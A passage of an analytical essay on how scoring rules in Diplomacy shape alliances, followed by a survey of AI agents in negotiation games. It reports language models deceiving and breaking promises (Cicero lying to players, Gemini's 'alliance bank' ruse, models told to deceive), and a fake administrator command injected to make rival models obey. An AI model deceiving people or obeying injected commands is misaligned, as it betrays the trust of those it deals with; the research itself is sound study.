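But eliminating Cleo is risky. Ada and Ben must take one of her centres each, because if either takes both, that player has 18 and wins alone. Suppose Ben takes both with probability p, and Ada never tries to. Ada then expects a score of (1 − p)/2 from the attack. This is better for her than leaving Cleo alone if p is less than 1/3 under draw-size scoring, 1/17 under proportional scoring, or 1/129 under sum-of-squares scoring. Draw-size scoring therefore gives allies a reason to attack a small survivor even when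 they don't fully trust each other.

Cleo can respond by threatening to act as kingmaker and let one of her attackers win. Under sum-of-squares scoring, she would lose few points by doing so, even compared with being left alone.

### Taking centres from an ally

If Ada and Ben have 12 centres each and a third player has 10, draw-size scoring gives Ada nothing for taking two centres from Ben unless they help her win alone. Under sum-of-squares scoring, taking those two centres raises her score in a draw from 0.371 to 0.495.

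If she takes the two centres from Cleo instead, the position becomes 14, 12 and 8, and Ada gets 0.485. Betraying her ally scores slightly more than attacking the outsider. The sum of squares falls more when a large player loses a centre than when a small one does, and the largest player within reach may well be an ally.

Ben also has reason to object when Ada takes both centres from Cleo, because his score falls from 0.371 to 0.356 even though he still has 12 centres. If Ada and Ben take one each, both their scores rise to 0.420. Under this rule, allies need to agree on whom to attack and how to share what they capture. Proportional scoring removes this concern, because Ben's score depends only on his own centres.

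In Diplomacy World, Brandon Fogel, who helped to design another scoring rule, counted how often taking a single centre from another player immediately raises the taker's score. Of roughly 79,000 possible captures, only 16% raise it at all under draw-size scoring. Under sum-of-squares scoring, 93% raise it by more than a hundredth of the total, compared with 66% under Carnage. Many of the positions counted rarely arise in play, and the percentages leave out the longer-term value of a centre to a player who hopes to reach 18.

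### Whether second place should count

Players have disagreed for decades about what someone who can't win should aim for. In the 1974 article *Objectives Other Than Winning*, Calhamer describes two schools. The "Win Only" school holds that a player who can't win should play for a draw. The "Strong Second" school also gives credit for finishing second behind a winner, and some of its members prefer this to a draw.

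Calhamer sided with the first school. If second place earns credit, the leader can offer to help another player finish second in return for support, and still win. The leader can't use a draw this way, because players can share a draw only if the leader fails to win. Calhamer also thought that a strong second-place player deserved some of the blame for the leader's win, because that player should have led the resistance.

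His example is a postal game in which the last three players held 17, 11 and 6 centres. The player with 11 could have secured second place by giving the leader one centre, which would have ended the game at 18, 10 and 6, but they cared only about wins and draws. The player with 6 would have settled for second place, but couldn't attack the player with 11 without letting the leader win at once. The two therefore joined forces and eventually got a three-way draw.

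A scoring rule can destroy such an alliance. If players always received their share of the centres, even after someone else won, the second player would lose only 1/34 by letting another player win, compared with 1/3 under draw-size scoring. The website webDiplomacy once used a rule called points per supply centre. A player called Peregrine Falcon, quoted in the forum thread *Moderate scoring systems* (2022), wrote that it rewarded players for letting someone else win.

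### The case for equal draws

Calhamer defends equal draws by arguing that survivors have achieved something that eliminated players have not. A player with ten centres who objects to sharing equally with a player who has one can refuse the draw and try to eliminate the smaller power. If that proves impossible, the small power must have some protection, such as a strong position, a friend, or enemies who can't agree on who should take its territory.

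Splitting a draw equally also gives the smallest power a reason to keep fighting. The larger powers may depend on its survival, because its collapse could let the leader win.

Players made a similar case in a webDiplomacy forum thread, *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (2019). One of them, Peregrine Falcon, pointed out that under sum-of-squares scoring, a power with a single centre receives between 1/546 and 1/184 of the points, even if its one unit is vital to stopping the leader. A leader with 17 centres can receive up to 85% of the points without winning.

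The thread took its name from an essay by a player called swordsman3003. In a later thread, *How often do games draw?*, swordsman3003 argued that scoring based on supply centres leaves badly weakened powers with little or nothing to play for. In the same post, he or she called players who give up mid-game the biggest problem in online Diplomacy, since even one can spoil a match for the others.

### The case for counting centres

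Calhamer conceded that equal draws may lead three or four players to ally from the start and eliminate everyone else. They may then agree to a draw because none of them has tried to weaken their allies. He saw no easy remedy, because making draws more valuable would tempt more players to do this, while making them less valuable would give players less reason to unite against a leader.

Under draw-size scoring, allies who can count on a small draw rarely break their alliance to try to win alone. *Tournament Scoring*, a series of blog posts, describes the resulting games as dull.

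In the 2019 thread, a player called captainmeme defended sum-of-squares scoring because it gives a leading player the same interests as someone trying to win alone. Both want the opposition to stay divided among many small powers. Draw-size scoring gives the leader a reason to eliminate those small powers, which may make winning alone harder.

Sum-of-squares scoring can also encourage weaker players to restrain the leader. Suppose the centres stand at 17, 11 and 6, as in Calhamer's game, and the leader loses three to the player in second place. The third player's score rises from 0.081 to 0.084, although this player has gained no centres. The increase is very small in this case, and the third player would gain far more by taking one centre from either opponent.

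Sum-of-squares scoring may also give small differences too much weight. *Tournament Scoring* gives the example of a game that ended with 12, 9, 8 and 5 centres. If the leader had taken one more centre from the player in second place, the leader's score would have risen from 0.459 to 0.525. Two draws at 0.525 score more than one outright win and one loss.

Proportional scoring is a compromise that teccles (2020) recommends in *Scoring systems* because small survivors keep a meaningful score and nobody has to care how the others divide their centres. Another player replied that this indifference removes the incentive to restrain the leader. teccles agreed but noted that players often restrain the leader anyway, early on because they want to lead themselves and later because they have to stop a lone win.

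### Scoring the alliances themselves

David Norman proposed scoring alliances first and players second. In *Scoring Draws*, he compares two games from the same tournament. In one, he and another player finished with 17 centres each, and draw-size scoring gave each of them 1/2. In the other, France also reached 17, and five opponents with 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2 centres had to stop fighting one another to hold a line against it. Draw-size scoring gave France only 1/6.

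Proportional scoring would give France 1/2, but Norman rejected it because the five allies could then gain by fighting among themselves when they needed to defend the line. Norman also thought the allies deserved equal credit, because each of them could have let France win, whether they had six centres or two.

Under Norman's rule, the players vote for a draw between alliances, each of which must be able to defend itself against any other. The alliances split the point equally, and each alliance splits its share equally among its members. If France faced an alliance of five, France would get 1/2 and each of the five would get 1/10. The five would have no reason to take centres from one another before the draw, or to eliminate a member unless the others could hold the line without that member.

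However, players may disagree about who was allied. In another of Norman's examples, England has 14 centres, Russia 13 and Italy 7. Italy survives only by threatening that if either neighbour attacks, it will hand the game to the other. Norman would count each player as a separate alliance, so each would get 1/3. If Italy and Russia counted as allies, they would get 1/4 each and England 1/2. England would therefore want to claim that Italy and Russia were allies, and they would both want to deny it.

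### What game records show

*A Diplomacy Game Should Always Result In A Draw* predicts that the game will end in a three-way or four-way draw if nobody misses a deadline and all seven players want to win or, failing that, want the smallest possible draw.

Another contributor to the thread on draw-size scoring, nopunin10did (2019), analysed a sample of 179 games from the website PlayDip. PlayDip used draw-size scoring for all its rated games, and the players could negotiate freely. nopunin10did found no significant link between the number of eliminated players and whether somebody won alone. The statistical output, which covers 178 games, implies that about half had a lone winner, so draw-size scoring evidently doesn't stop players from winning alone, at least in this group.

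nopunin10did also calculated what the player with the most centres would have scored under the sum-of-squares formula, and found a strong link between this number and a lone win. But the calculation used the final positions. A lone winner has at least 18 centres, so the formula gives at least 324/580, or 0.56, while the leader in a draw often has much less. Much of the link therefore comes from the definition of a win. nopunin10did acknowledged the problem and suggested using positions from the middle of games instead.

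Every game in the sample used the same rule, so the data can't show whether another rule would have changed how people played. It is also unclear how nopunin10did chose the games.

Fogel compares games under different rules, including Tribute, which Fogel and three other players designed to reward the leader. Each game is worth 100 points. In a draw, each survivor gets 1 point per centre and an equal share of another 66 points. Each survivor who isn't in first place then gives the leader 1 point for every centre the leader has above six. Players who tie for first place share these points.

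If Ada, Ben and Cleo finish with 12, 12 and 10 centres, Ada and Ben get 37 points each and Cleo gets 26. If Ada takes one centre from Ben, she rises to 49 points and he falls to 26, while Cleo gets 25. Finishing just behind an ally is therefore nearly as bad as finishing last. Under sum-of-squares scoring, Ben would lose about 6 points out of 100 from the same move, instead of 11.

Players responded by arranging ties. In the first round of one Tribute tournament, two or more players shared first place in five of seven games. In an online league that used both Tribute and sum-of-squares scoring, ties for first place were significantly more common under Tribute. Fogel concludes that an alliance under Tribute must be truly equal to last until the end.

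The evidence for this explanation is weak. The samples are small, and many players at the tournament said they wanted only enough points to reach the final without becoming a target in the next round. In the league, only one of the first seven Tribute games ended in a tie for first place, compared with three of the six played after the tournament, perhaps because players copied a tactic they had seen there. Ties were also more common at another event that used Carnage than in the league's Tribute games.

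A player in the thread *Two Tier Scoring* says that time limits usually stop face-to-face games early, and that most end in five-way draws. Draw-size scoring would then give nearly everyone the same score, so organisers use ranks or centre counts to separate the players. Because allies know roughly when the last move will come, they have a good opportunity to take a centre from a partner who has no time to respond.

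### The rule that AI researchers chose

Much AI research uses no-press Diplomacy, in which players can communicate only through their orders. Most of this research measures success by sum-of-squares scoring, which researchers can apply automatically to any final position.

Gray and colleagues also built the rule into their agent, SearchBot. It learned to imitate people by training on 46,148 online games. It learned to predict the final sum-of-squares scores from any position and used these predictions to compare possible orders. But when SearchBot played anonymously against people on webDiplomacy, the human host of each game chose the scoring rule.

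SearchBot averaged 26.6% in 116 of these games, compared with 14.3% for an average player. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, its draws were worth about 0.35 each and produced nearly half of its total score. The average therefore depends heavily on the rules the hosts chose, and isn't strictly comparable with SearchBot's scores against other programs.

An agent that values positions by one scoring rule may also play badly under another. When three players hold 16, 16 and 2 centers, an agent trained on sum-of-squares scores sees almost no benefit in eliminating the smallest. If the host has chosen draw-size scoring, the agent may miss a chance to raise its share of the points from a third to a half. The human games it learned from could instead encourage it to eliminate that player. According to Peregrine Falcon in 2019, draw-size scoring was the default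 on webDiplomacy, so many of the people SearchBot imitated had probably played for smaller draws.

The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent finishes every game in a three-way draw, with 2 centres to the other survivors' 16 each, while another agent wins a quarter of its games and loses the rest. Draw-size scoring ranks the first agent higher, at 0.333 to 0.25, but sum-of-squares scoring ranks it lower, at 0.008 to 0.25.

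The results of Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) in *DipLLM* show a smaller reversal. The researchers trained a language model, DipLLM, to choose orders for one unit at a time and compared it with four earlier agents in no-press games. In each game, one agent controlled a single power and copies of another agent controlled the other six.

| Agent | Sum-of-squares score | Won alone | Survived without winning | Lost all centres |
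|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipLLM | 23.0% | 22.3% | 50.3% | 27.4% |
| Cicero | 20.8% | 20.5% | 50.1% | 29.4% |
| DNVI | 6.6% | 4.3% | 35.8% | 59.9% |
| DORA | 5.7% | 4.7% | 33.0% | 62.3% |
| DipNet | 1.8% | 1.1% | 30.1% | 68.8% |

DNVI has a higher score than DORA, but DORA won slightly more often, so it would rank higher if only lone wins counted. DipLLM leads Cicero on every measure in the table, so its advantage probably doesn't depend on the scoring rule. But we can't calculate their draw-size scores, because Xu and colleagues count a player as a survivor whether the game ended in a draw or another player won.

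All the agents in this comparison chose their orders without the search that Cicero normally uses. In a separate test, DipLLM won more than its share of games against six copies of Cicero with search. DipLLM needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero.

### Rules that don't divide a fixed total

The rulebook's words "share equally" don't have to mean that players in a draw split a fixed number of points. In the 2019 thread, captainmeme suggested that the intended rule was closer to 100 points for a lone win, 10 for each player in any draw and nothing for a defeat. Ada and Ben would then get 10 each whether or not Cleo survived, so they would have no reason to eliminate her unless it helped one of them win alone. In a permanent ranking, however, players could collect points simply by playing more games.

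Some video games let players decide whether allies can win together. In the strategy game *Age of Empires II*, players can turn on a setting called allied victory, which gives each ally a full win once they have beaten everyone else. With the setting off, allies must eventually fight each other. They can play with the same armies on the same map under either setting.

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, change the aim of the game more radically. They wanted to test whether AI agents could cooperate for everyone's benefit. Ordinary Diplomacy is constant-sum, so players can't all benefit from cooperating. They also expected skilled players of the ordinary game to put much of their effort into deceiving and undermining one another.

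Welfare Diplomacy has no winner. The game lasts for a fixed number of years, and at the end of each year, every player receives welfare points equal to her centres minus her units. For example, a player with five centres and two units gets three points. Players try to collect as many points as possible, so they all benefit if they disband units together. But a player who disbands too many units may tempt her neighbours to take her centres.

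Mukobi and colleagues use a simplified game to show how peace can be stable. Six or more players each have a home centre and an unclaimed centre next to it. Everyone takes the nearby centre and then disbands all units in an agreed year. If one player cheats, the others rebuild and take her centres. This strategy is a Nash equilibrium for every agreed year except two years before the end, when a cheat has time to seize undefended centres but the others don't have time to retaliate. The earlier the players disband, the more points everyone gets.

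Players can still disagree about how to divide the gains. In a second version, two players border the same unclaimed centre. Peace is stable whichever of them takes it, but each would rather take it herself. If they can't agree, they may both end up worse off.

The experiments used language models from 2023, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. All seven players in a game normally used the same model, and they could exchange messages. Mukobi and colleagues ran five games per setting, each lasting ten game years. They multiplied the seven players' average points per year, so the result was high only if everyone did reasonably well. By this measure, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than players who moved at random. Players also took fewer centres from one another than in ordinary Diplomacy.

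Most of the models achieved this by disarming, which left them vulnerable. When Mukobi and colleagues introduced one or two players designed to exploit the others, most of the models proved easy to exploit. When every player used GPT-4 with the exploiting strategy, the group's welfare fell. The models are now several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current ones would defend a peace agreement.

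## Alliances made by talk among people and language models

The players in Welfare Diplomacy could promise one another peace, but the rules didn't make them keep their word. Most alliances in competitive games depend on promises like these. Economists call such communication cheap talk because players give up nothing by making a promise and aren't bound by it.

Cheap talk can still help allies. If two players want to attack a province together, they can agree on who moves in and who supports, and neither then has a reason to do anything else. A player can also tell an ally what she intends so that the ally doesn't waste units guarding against her, but the ally has to trust her, since she may be lying. Over many turns, her allies can compare what she said with what she did to decide how far to believe her next promise.

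### When betrayal pays

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are the last survivors in a game of Diplomacy with draw-size scoring. If Ben sends all his units against Cleo, he and Ada can eliminate her, but this leaves his border with Ada open. Ada promises not to cross it.

If Ada keeps her promise, she and Ben share a draw and get 1/2 each. If she attacks Ben, she has a 40% chance of winning alone. If the attack fails, Ben and Cleo join forces against her, and she can expect 0.2 while they expect 0.4 each. Betrayal is therefore worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 to her, slightly more than the 1/2 she gets by keeping her promise.

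Ben can work this out too. If he trusts Ada and she attacks, he can expect 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If he guards his border instead, Cleo survives and all three share a draw, which gives him 1/3. So he guards it, and Ada gets 1/3 instead of 1/2. She loses 0.17 because she could have gained 0.02 by cheating, even if she meant to be honest.

In general, if w is Ada's chance of winning at once and r is her expected score after a failed attack, betrayal raises her expected score when w + (1 − w)r > 1/2. Her promise would be credible if Ben and Cleo could hold her to 0.1 after a failed attack, because betrayal would then be worth only 0.46. It would also be credible if the three expected to play again and she would lose more than 0.02 in later games through a reputation for treachery. Her exact words matter less, since a player who planned to attack would make the same promise.

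### Agents that punish broken agreements

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, studied this problem at DeepMind with agents that exchanged formal offers instead of sentences. The researchers took agents that could already play without communication and gave them two ways to agree on the next turn's orders:

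- *Mutual Proposal.* A pair of agents can agree only to keep the peace for one turn. Neither may then move against the other's units or supply centres, or help anyone else do so. The agreement takes effect if both propose it.
- *Propose-Choose.* Each agent can offer every other agent a complete set of orders for the two of them. It then chooses one of the offers it has made or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same one.

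The agents looked for good offers by simulating the next turn. Under Propose-Choose, they aimed for the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. By this standard, a deal that raises each side's chance of winning by 4 percentage points (a product of 16) is better than one that raises one side's chance by 7 points and the other's by 2 (a product of 14), although the second has the larger total gain.

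The first experiments used binding agreements. Under Propose-Choose, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't, and under Mutual Proposal they won up to 56% more often.

Kramár and colleagues then stopped enforcing agreements and added agents that broke them. A Simple Deviator accepted deals but ignored them when choosing its orders. A Conditional Deviator assumed that its partner would keep the deal and looked for its best orders on that assumption. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as honest negotiators.

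The researchers tried two defences. Some honest agents refused all further deals with an agent that had cheated them. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, also tried to make the cheat lose. They switched from maximising their own chance of winning, V_i, to maximising V_i − αV_j, where V_j is the cheat's chance and α was set to 1. Suppose one move would leave a Sanctioning Agent with a 22% chance and the cheat with 30%, while another would leave them with 19% and 22%. The first move scores −0.08 and the second −0.03, so the agent chooses the second, giving up 3 percentage points to take 8 from the cheat.

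Refusing deals greatly reduced the Deviators' advantage. Active punishment reversed it when the punishers outnumbered the Deviators.

A more careful cheat could still gain slightly. The Learned Deviator kept all its agreements until the immediate gain from cheating was large enough and the others' ability to retaliate was small enough, the same two considerations as in Ada's choice. With the best thresholds, it won 1.0% to 1.7% more often than the punishers, depending on the protocol, while keeping at least 99.7% of its agreements. Under Mutual Proposal, it first cheated on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it cheated, though it may already have been in a strong position.

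Players can free-ride by leaving others to punish a cheat, just as they can by leaving others to oppose a leader. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers was close to an equilibrium but not completely stable, so agents that kept learning might gradually stop punishing or start to cheat.

### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary English. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, it made a plan first and then wrote messages to fit:

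1. Cicero predicted what every player would do from the position on the board and its conversations with them.
2. It chose its own orders in response to those predictions.
3. For the player it was addressing, it considered the orders that this player was likely to give and picked the ones that would help Cicero most.
4. A language model trained on human games wrote a message that matched both sets of orders.
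5. Filters tried to remove nonsense, messages that contradicted the plan, and messages that gave away too much to an opponent.

Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it followed the latest version. So a message that was honest when Cicero sent it could be false by the time orders were due.

Its earlier messages did have some influence on its final choice. Cicero chose the action a that maximised

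u(a) + λ log τ(a),

where u(a) is the action's expected value, τ(a) is the estimated probability that a person would choose it after the same conversation, and λ was 0.003. Suppose a person who had made a certain promise would keep it with probability 0.9 and carry out a particular betrayal with probability 0.01. The second term then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × ln 90, or about 0.0135. If a win is worth 1, a gain of little more than a hundredth of a win would be enough for Cicero to choose the betrayal.

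Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league without telling its 82 opponents that they were playing an AI. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disputed this after reading the transcripts. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England against an invasion there, and once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that it was ready. Cicero made the plan with Germany before the promise to England, so this wasn't simply a change of plan. In another game, Cicero was offline for ten minutes and afterwards claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.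 Its method for keeping messages truthful dealt with orders in the game, so it offered little protection against lies about anything else.

These examples show that Cicero could deceive people, but not how often it did. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 more games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), this time with people who knew that some players were bots. A program compared each player's promises with that player's orders.

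| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|
| Cicero to a human | 0.76% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% |
| Human to another human | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero was more reliable than people. But only about half of the messages the program flagged were real broken commitments, and it couldn't detect a betrayal that developed over a long conversation. It also counted a broken promise about a minor move the same as one that decided the game.

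People nevertheless suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They were poor at detecting lies, at least from one another. Players admitted that 45 of their messages to other humans were lies, and the recipients spotted only five of these.

The AI Cicero won 20 of 24 games of Diplomacy with people but was less persuasive than they were. When it suggested a move that a person hadn't planned, the person adopted it 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for suggestions from other people. In a separate test with only copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication gained a player an estimated 0.2 supply centres, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won mainly through tactics.

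### Secret objectives in Cooperate to Compete

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that depends more on negotiation and less on tactics. It is a small version of the conquest game Risk, with four players and 12 territories. Most of the territories belong to four regions, and each player secretly aims to capture two diagonally opposite regions. The first player to do so wins alone.

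Each player's target is a diagonal pair of regions. Four regions have only two such pairs, so any two players want either the same two regions or two entirely different ones. Players with different targets are natural allies, at least until one of them is about to win. But neither can be sure what the other wants, and players see only the territories they own or border.

On each turn, a player can start one private conversation of up to eight messages. Players may lie, and nothing enforces their agreements. A player can also place up to two troops on an opponent's territory, so she can back a promise with something of immediate value.

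In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, then allied with both Blue and Green and persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive it and kept receiving its help. Yellow finally betrayed Blue and won.

O'Neill and colleagues ran over 1,100 games with more than 16,000 private conversations. They used six models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT 5.2, GPT 4.1 Mini, and Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. Forty people from the University of California, Berkeley played in 82 of the games, with one person against three models in each. Models then played from the same starting positions in the person's place.

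| | Humans | Mix of all six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Negotiations with a deceptive message | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

People bargained harder than the models and rarely promised troops. They also dealt with more of their opponents and were more willing to attack players they had negotiated with.

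O'Neill and colleagues conclude that people were significantly less reliable partners than the models. Their detailed results support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap between people and the mix of models was about 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. The gap in deals accepted without a counteroffer is clear for Gemini but falls just short of statistical significance for the mix.

Gemini kept more of its agreements than the average model but also sent deceptive messages in more of its negotiations. Both are possible because a player can mislead an ally about her objective without breaking a promise. The researchers identified deception from the models' private reasoning, so they couldn't measure it in people.

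They next changed the instructions given to the models and measured the effect over 162 starting positions.

| Change | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Deal with only one opponent | 16.7% |
| Bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Seek more troops from opponents | 30.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

A model won little more than half as often when it couldn't negotiate, so talk was clearly useful even though promises weren't binding. Limiting a model to one partner may also have hurt its results, but that drop was not statistically significant.

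The instruction to deceive produced the highest win rate, but the win rates of the three successful changes are too close to rank. The instruction raised the share of negotiations with a deceptive message from 21% to 83%, while the share of agreements kept fell only from 71% to 62%, so the deceivers kept most of their agreements and lied about other things. Their opponents had the original instructions. Only one player can win each game, so if all four had received the new instruction, their average win rate could not have exceeded 25%.

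### General-purpose models in Diplomacy

Cicero needed special training on human games, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harness that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy without it. The harness is a program that connects a model to the game. It describes the board in words, lists the legal orders, and gives the model a private diary and its own current rating of each rival, from enemy to ally. If the model gives an unusable order, the harness prompts it again, and if the retries also fail, the unit stays where it is.

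In the main test, each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Players had three rounds of messages before each set of orders, and the games stopped in the game year 1925. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had the highest scores, which were close to each other.

Without messages, o3 beat Kimi K2 by a clear margin. It had kept good relations with its neighbours while growing powerful, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that these relations made it less likely to take their territory. A strong player may therefore do less well if it honours its alliances.

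To study promises, the researchers had GPT-4o read the messages and orders from eight games for each of four models. On average, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises. The table shows what percentage of each type of promise the models broke.

| Type of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Kimi K2 | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay neutral | 10.4% | 25.3% | 29.9% | 23.2% |
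| Defence, such as not attacking | 18.9% | 34.1% | 49.3% | 28.7% |
| Attack together | 59.8% | 62.3% | 61.6% | 78.1% |
| Support a unit | 65.8% | 74.4% | 71.8% | 76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would have most limited their freedom. But the count of broken promises includes failures to act, and the models often got support orders wrong. A model has to write a correct order to support an ally, whereas it can stay neutral by doing nothing. Some apparent betrayals may therefore have been mistakes, and more capable models might keep more of their promises without being more loyal.

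Counting a single broken promise as a betrayal also sets a low bar. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), a study of online Diplomacy games between people, counted a betrayal only when an established friendship ended in at least two hostile acts. To qualify as friends, both players had to have helped each other repeatedly over at least three game seasons.

Duffy and colleagues also tested how easily talk could change a model's allegiances. A model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all controlled by Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. In another version, Turkey could insert a fake administrator's command that told the recipient to obey. This succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 11% for lies. Such a command gives the recipient no reason to ally, so an alliance formed this way is weak evidence that allying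 would benefit both sides.

### So Long Sucker against people

In January 2026, an independent project had language models play So Long Sucker, a game only one player can win. The project's web page, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, reports 146 games between Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B. GPT-OSS won 67% of short games, where each player started with three chips, but Gemini won 70% of games with the usual seven. An earlier post about the project, *AI Deception, "Alliance Banks," and Institutional Lying*, gave Gemini's win rate in the seven-chip games as 90%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

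Gemini often offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping in what it called an "alliance bank". It promised to return them later, then declared the bank closed and won. Gemini needed those chips to win, and without them the players who had handed them over had no way to punish it.

The project then opened the game to the public, with one person playing against three models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B joined the original four models. People won 535 of 605 completed games (88.4%), compared with 25% if all four players had won equally often. Qwen3 did best among the models, winning 9.4% of its games, while Gemini 3 Flash won only 3.7%.

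When the models captured a pile and could choose a target, they targeted another model 86% of the time. A model choosing at random among two other models and one person would do so about 67% of the time. The models might have done better by allying against the person, who could let them weaken one another and then defeat the survivors.

The win rate may be too high, because players finished only about a tenth of the games they opened and may have quit some because they were losing. The project rejects this explanation because only 0.7% of the people who left after playing at least one turn had already been eliminated. But most of them left before anyone had been eliminated, when some may already have been losing.

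### Hidden teams

In games such as Werewolf, members of the hidden team win together, but they must help each other without revealing that they are allies.

In one version of Werewolf, two werewolves play against five villagers. The werewolves know each other, but each villager knows only her own role. Every day, the players vote to eliminate someone and then learn that player's role. Every night, the werewolves secretly eliminate a villager. The villagers win if they eliminate both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players. If every vote were random, the werewolves would win about 77% of games (27 in 35).

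Suppose Ada and Ben are the werewolves, and on the first day the villagers suspect Ada. If Ben says nothing, they vote her out. After the next night he faces four villagers alone, and if later votes are random, the werewolves still have an 8/15 (53%) chance of winning. If he defends her successfully, the players vote out a villager instead, and the werewolves' chance rises to 13/15 (87%). But if his defence fails, the villagers learn that he defended a werewolf and vote him out next.

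Ben should therefore defend Ada only if his chance of success is more than 8/13, or about 62%. Voting involves a similar trade-off. Two werewolves who always vote together can swing a close vote, but the villagers can identify them by comparing voting records. The werewolves can use their private talks at night to plan when to disagree in public.

The villagers cannot talk privately, because the werewolves hear everything they say. A villager who announces a useful suspicion may help the werewolves decide whom to eliminate that night.

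Park and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in a game of this type, in which GPT-4 killed other players and convinced the survivors that it was innocent. The experiment tests whether a model can hide its own role, which is easier than doing so while coordinating with a hidden partner. *The Traitors* (2025) simulates deception and trust among several language models, and *Beyond What to Say* (2026) is about when a Werewolf agent should speak.

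### Partners described as similar

Language models often play with copies of themselves, which may give them another reason to cooperate. If two players are sure to make the same decision, either both will cooperate or both will defect, and mutual cooperation is better. Game theorists usually reject this argument because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. The argument is more plausible for two copies of the same program than for two people.

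Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models in the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model a figure between 0% and 100% for its similarity to the other player, and sampled each decision ten times.

| Model | Response to higher similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100% |
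| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80% similarity (70% of the time), but never at 100% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions throughout, with a slow rise in cooperation |

The six models in the first row began to cooperate every time at a similarity between 60% and 80%. Their reasoning usually mentioned their own payoff and seldom the common good, so they probably weren't cooperating out of loyalty to their own kind. Many treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice.

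This doesn't specify what the other player does when the choices aren't linked. In the first section's payoffs, mutual cooperation gives 3, mutual defection 1, lone defection 5 and lone cooperation 0. If X is the similarity score and an unlinked partner always defects, cooperation is worth 3X and defection 1, so a model should cooperate when X is above 1/3. If an unlinked partner always does the opposite, defection is worth X + 5(1 − X), and the threshold rises to 5/7, or about 71%.

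Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded to similarity scores even when the scores were only random noise. An opponent could therefore exploit such a model by claiming to resemble it.

Cooperation became much harder to achieve with more than two players. The researchers' formal model may help explain why. If each of n players expects every other player to copy a change of strategy with probability b, each player's payoff can fall below that of the best common strategy by at most R(1 − b^(n−1)), where R is the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs. With b = 0.9, this limit is 10% of R for two players but 47% for seven.

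This kind of similarity may not help players form an alliance against an outsider. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo are copies of one model in the naming game from the first section. If all three adopt the same strategy, each expects 1/3 of the pot, whatever that strategy is. Ada and Ben can gain only if something leads them to choose each other over Cleo, for example if she were a different model and both knew it. Kundu and colleagues' two-player tests can't show whether models would use similarity in this way, because the models never had to choose a partner or leave anyone out.

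In 16 games of So Long Sucker among four copies of Gemini 3 Flash, the copies proposed taking turns to capture piles and never used the alliance bank, and each won about a quarter of the time. They may have recognised that they were playing with a similar partner, or found that the other copies accepted their proposals to take turns more often than different models did.

Copies of the same model didn't manage to combine against a person. People won about 91% of games against three copies of one model and about 86% against mixed groups. The project's conclusion is that mixed groups are harder to beat, but the difference is small and could be due to chance or to which models were in each group. The most striking figure, a 60% human win rate against one mixed group, comes from only five games.

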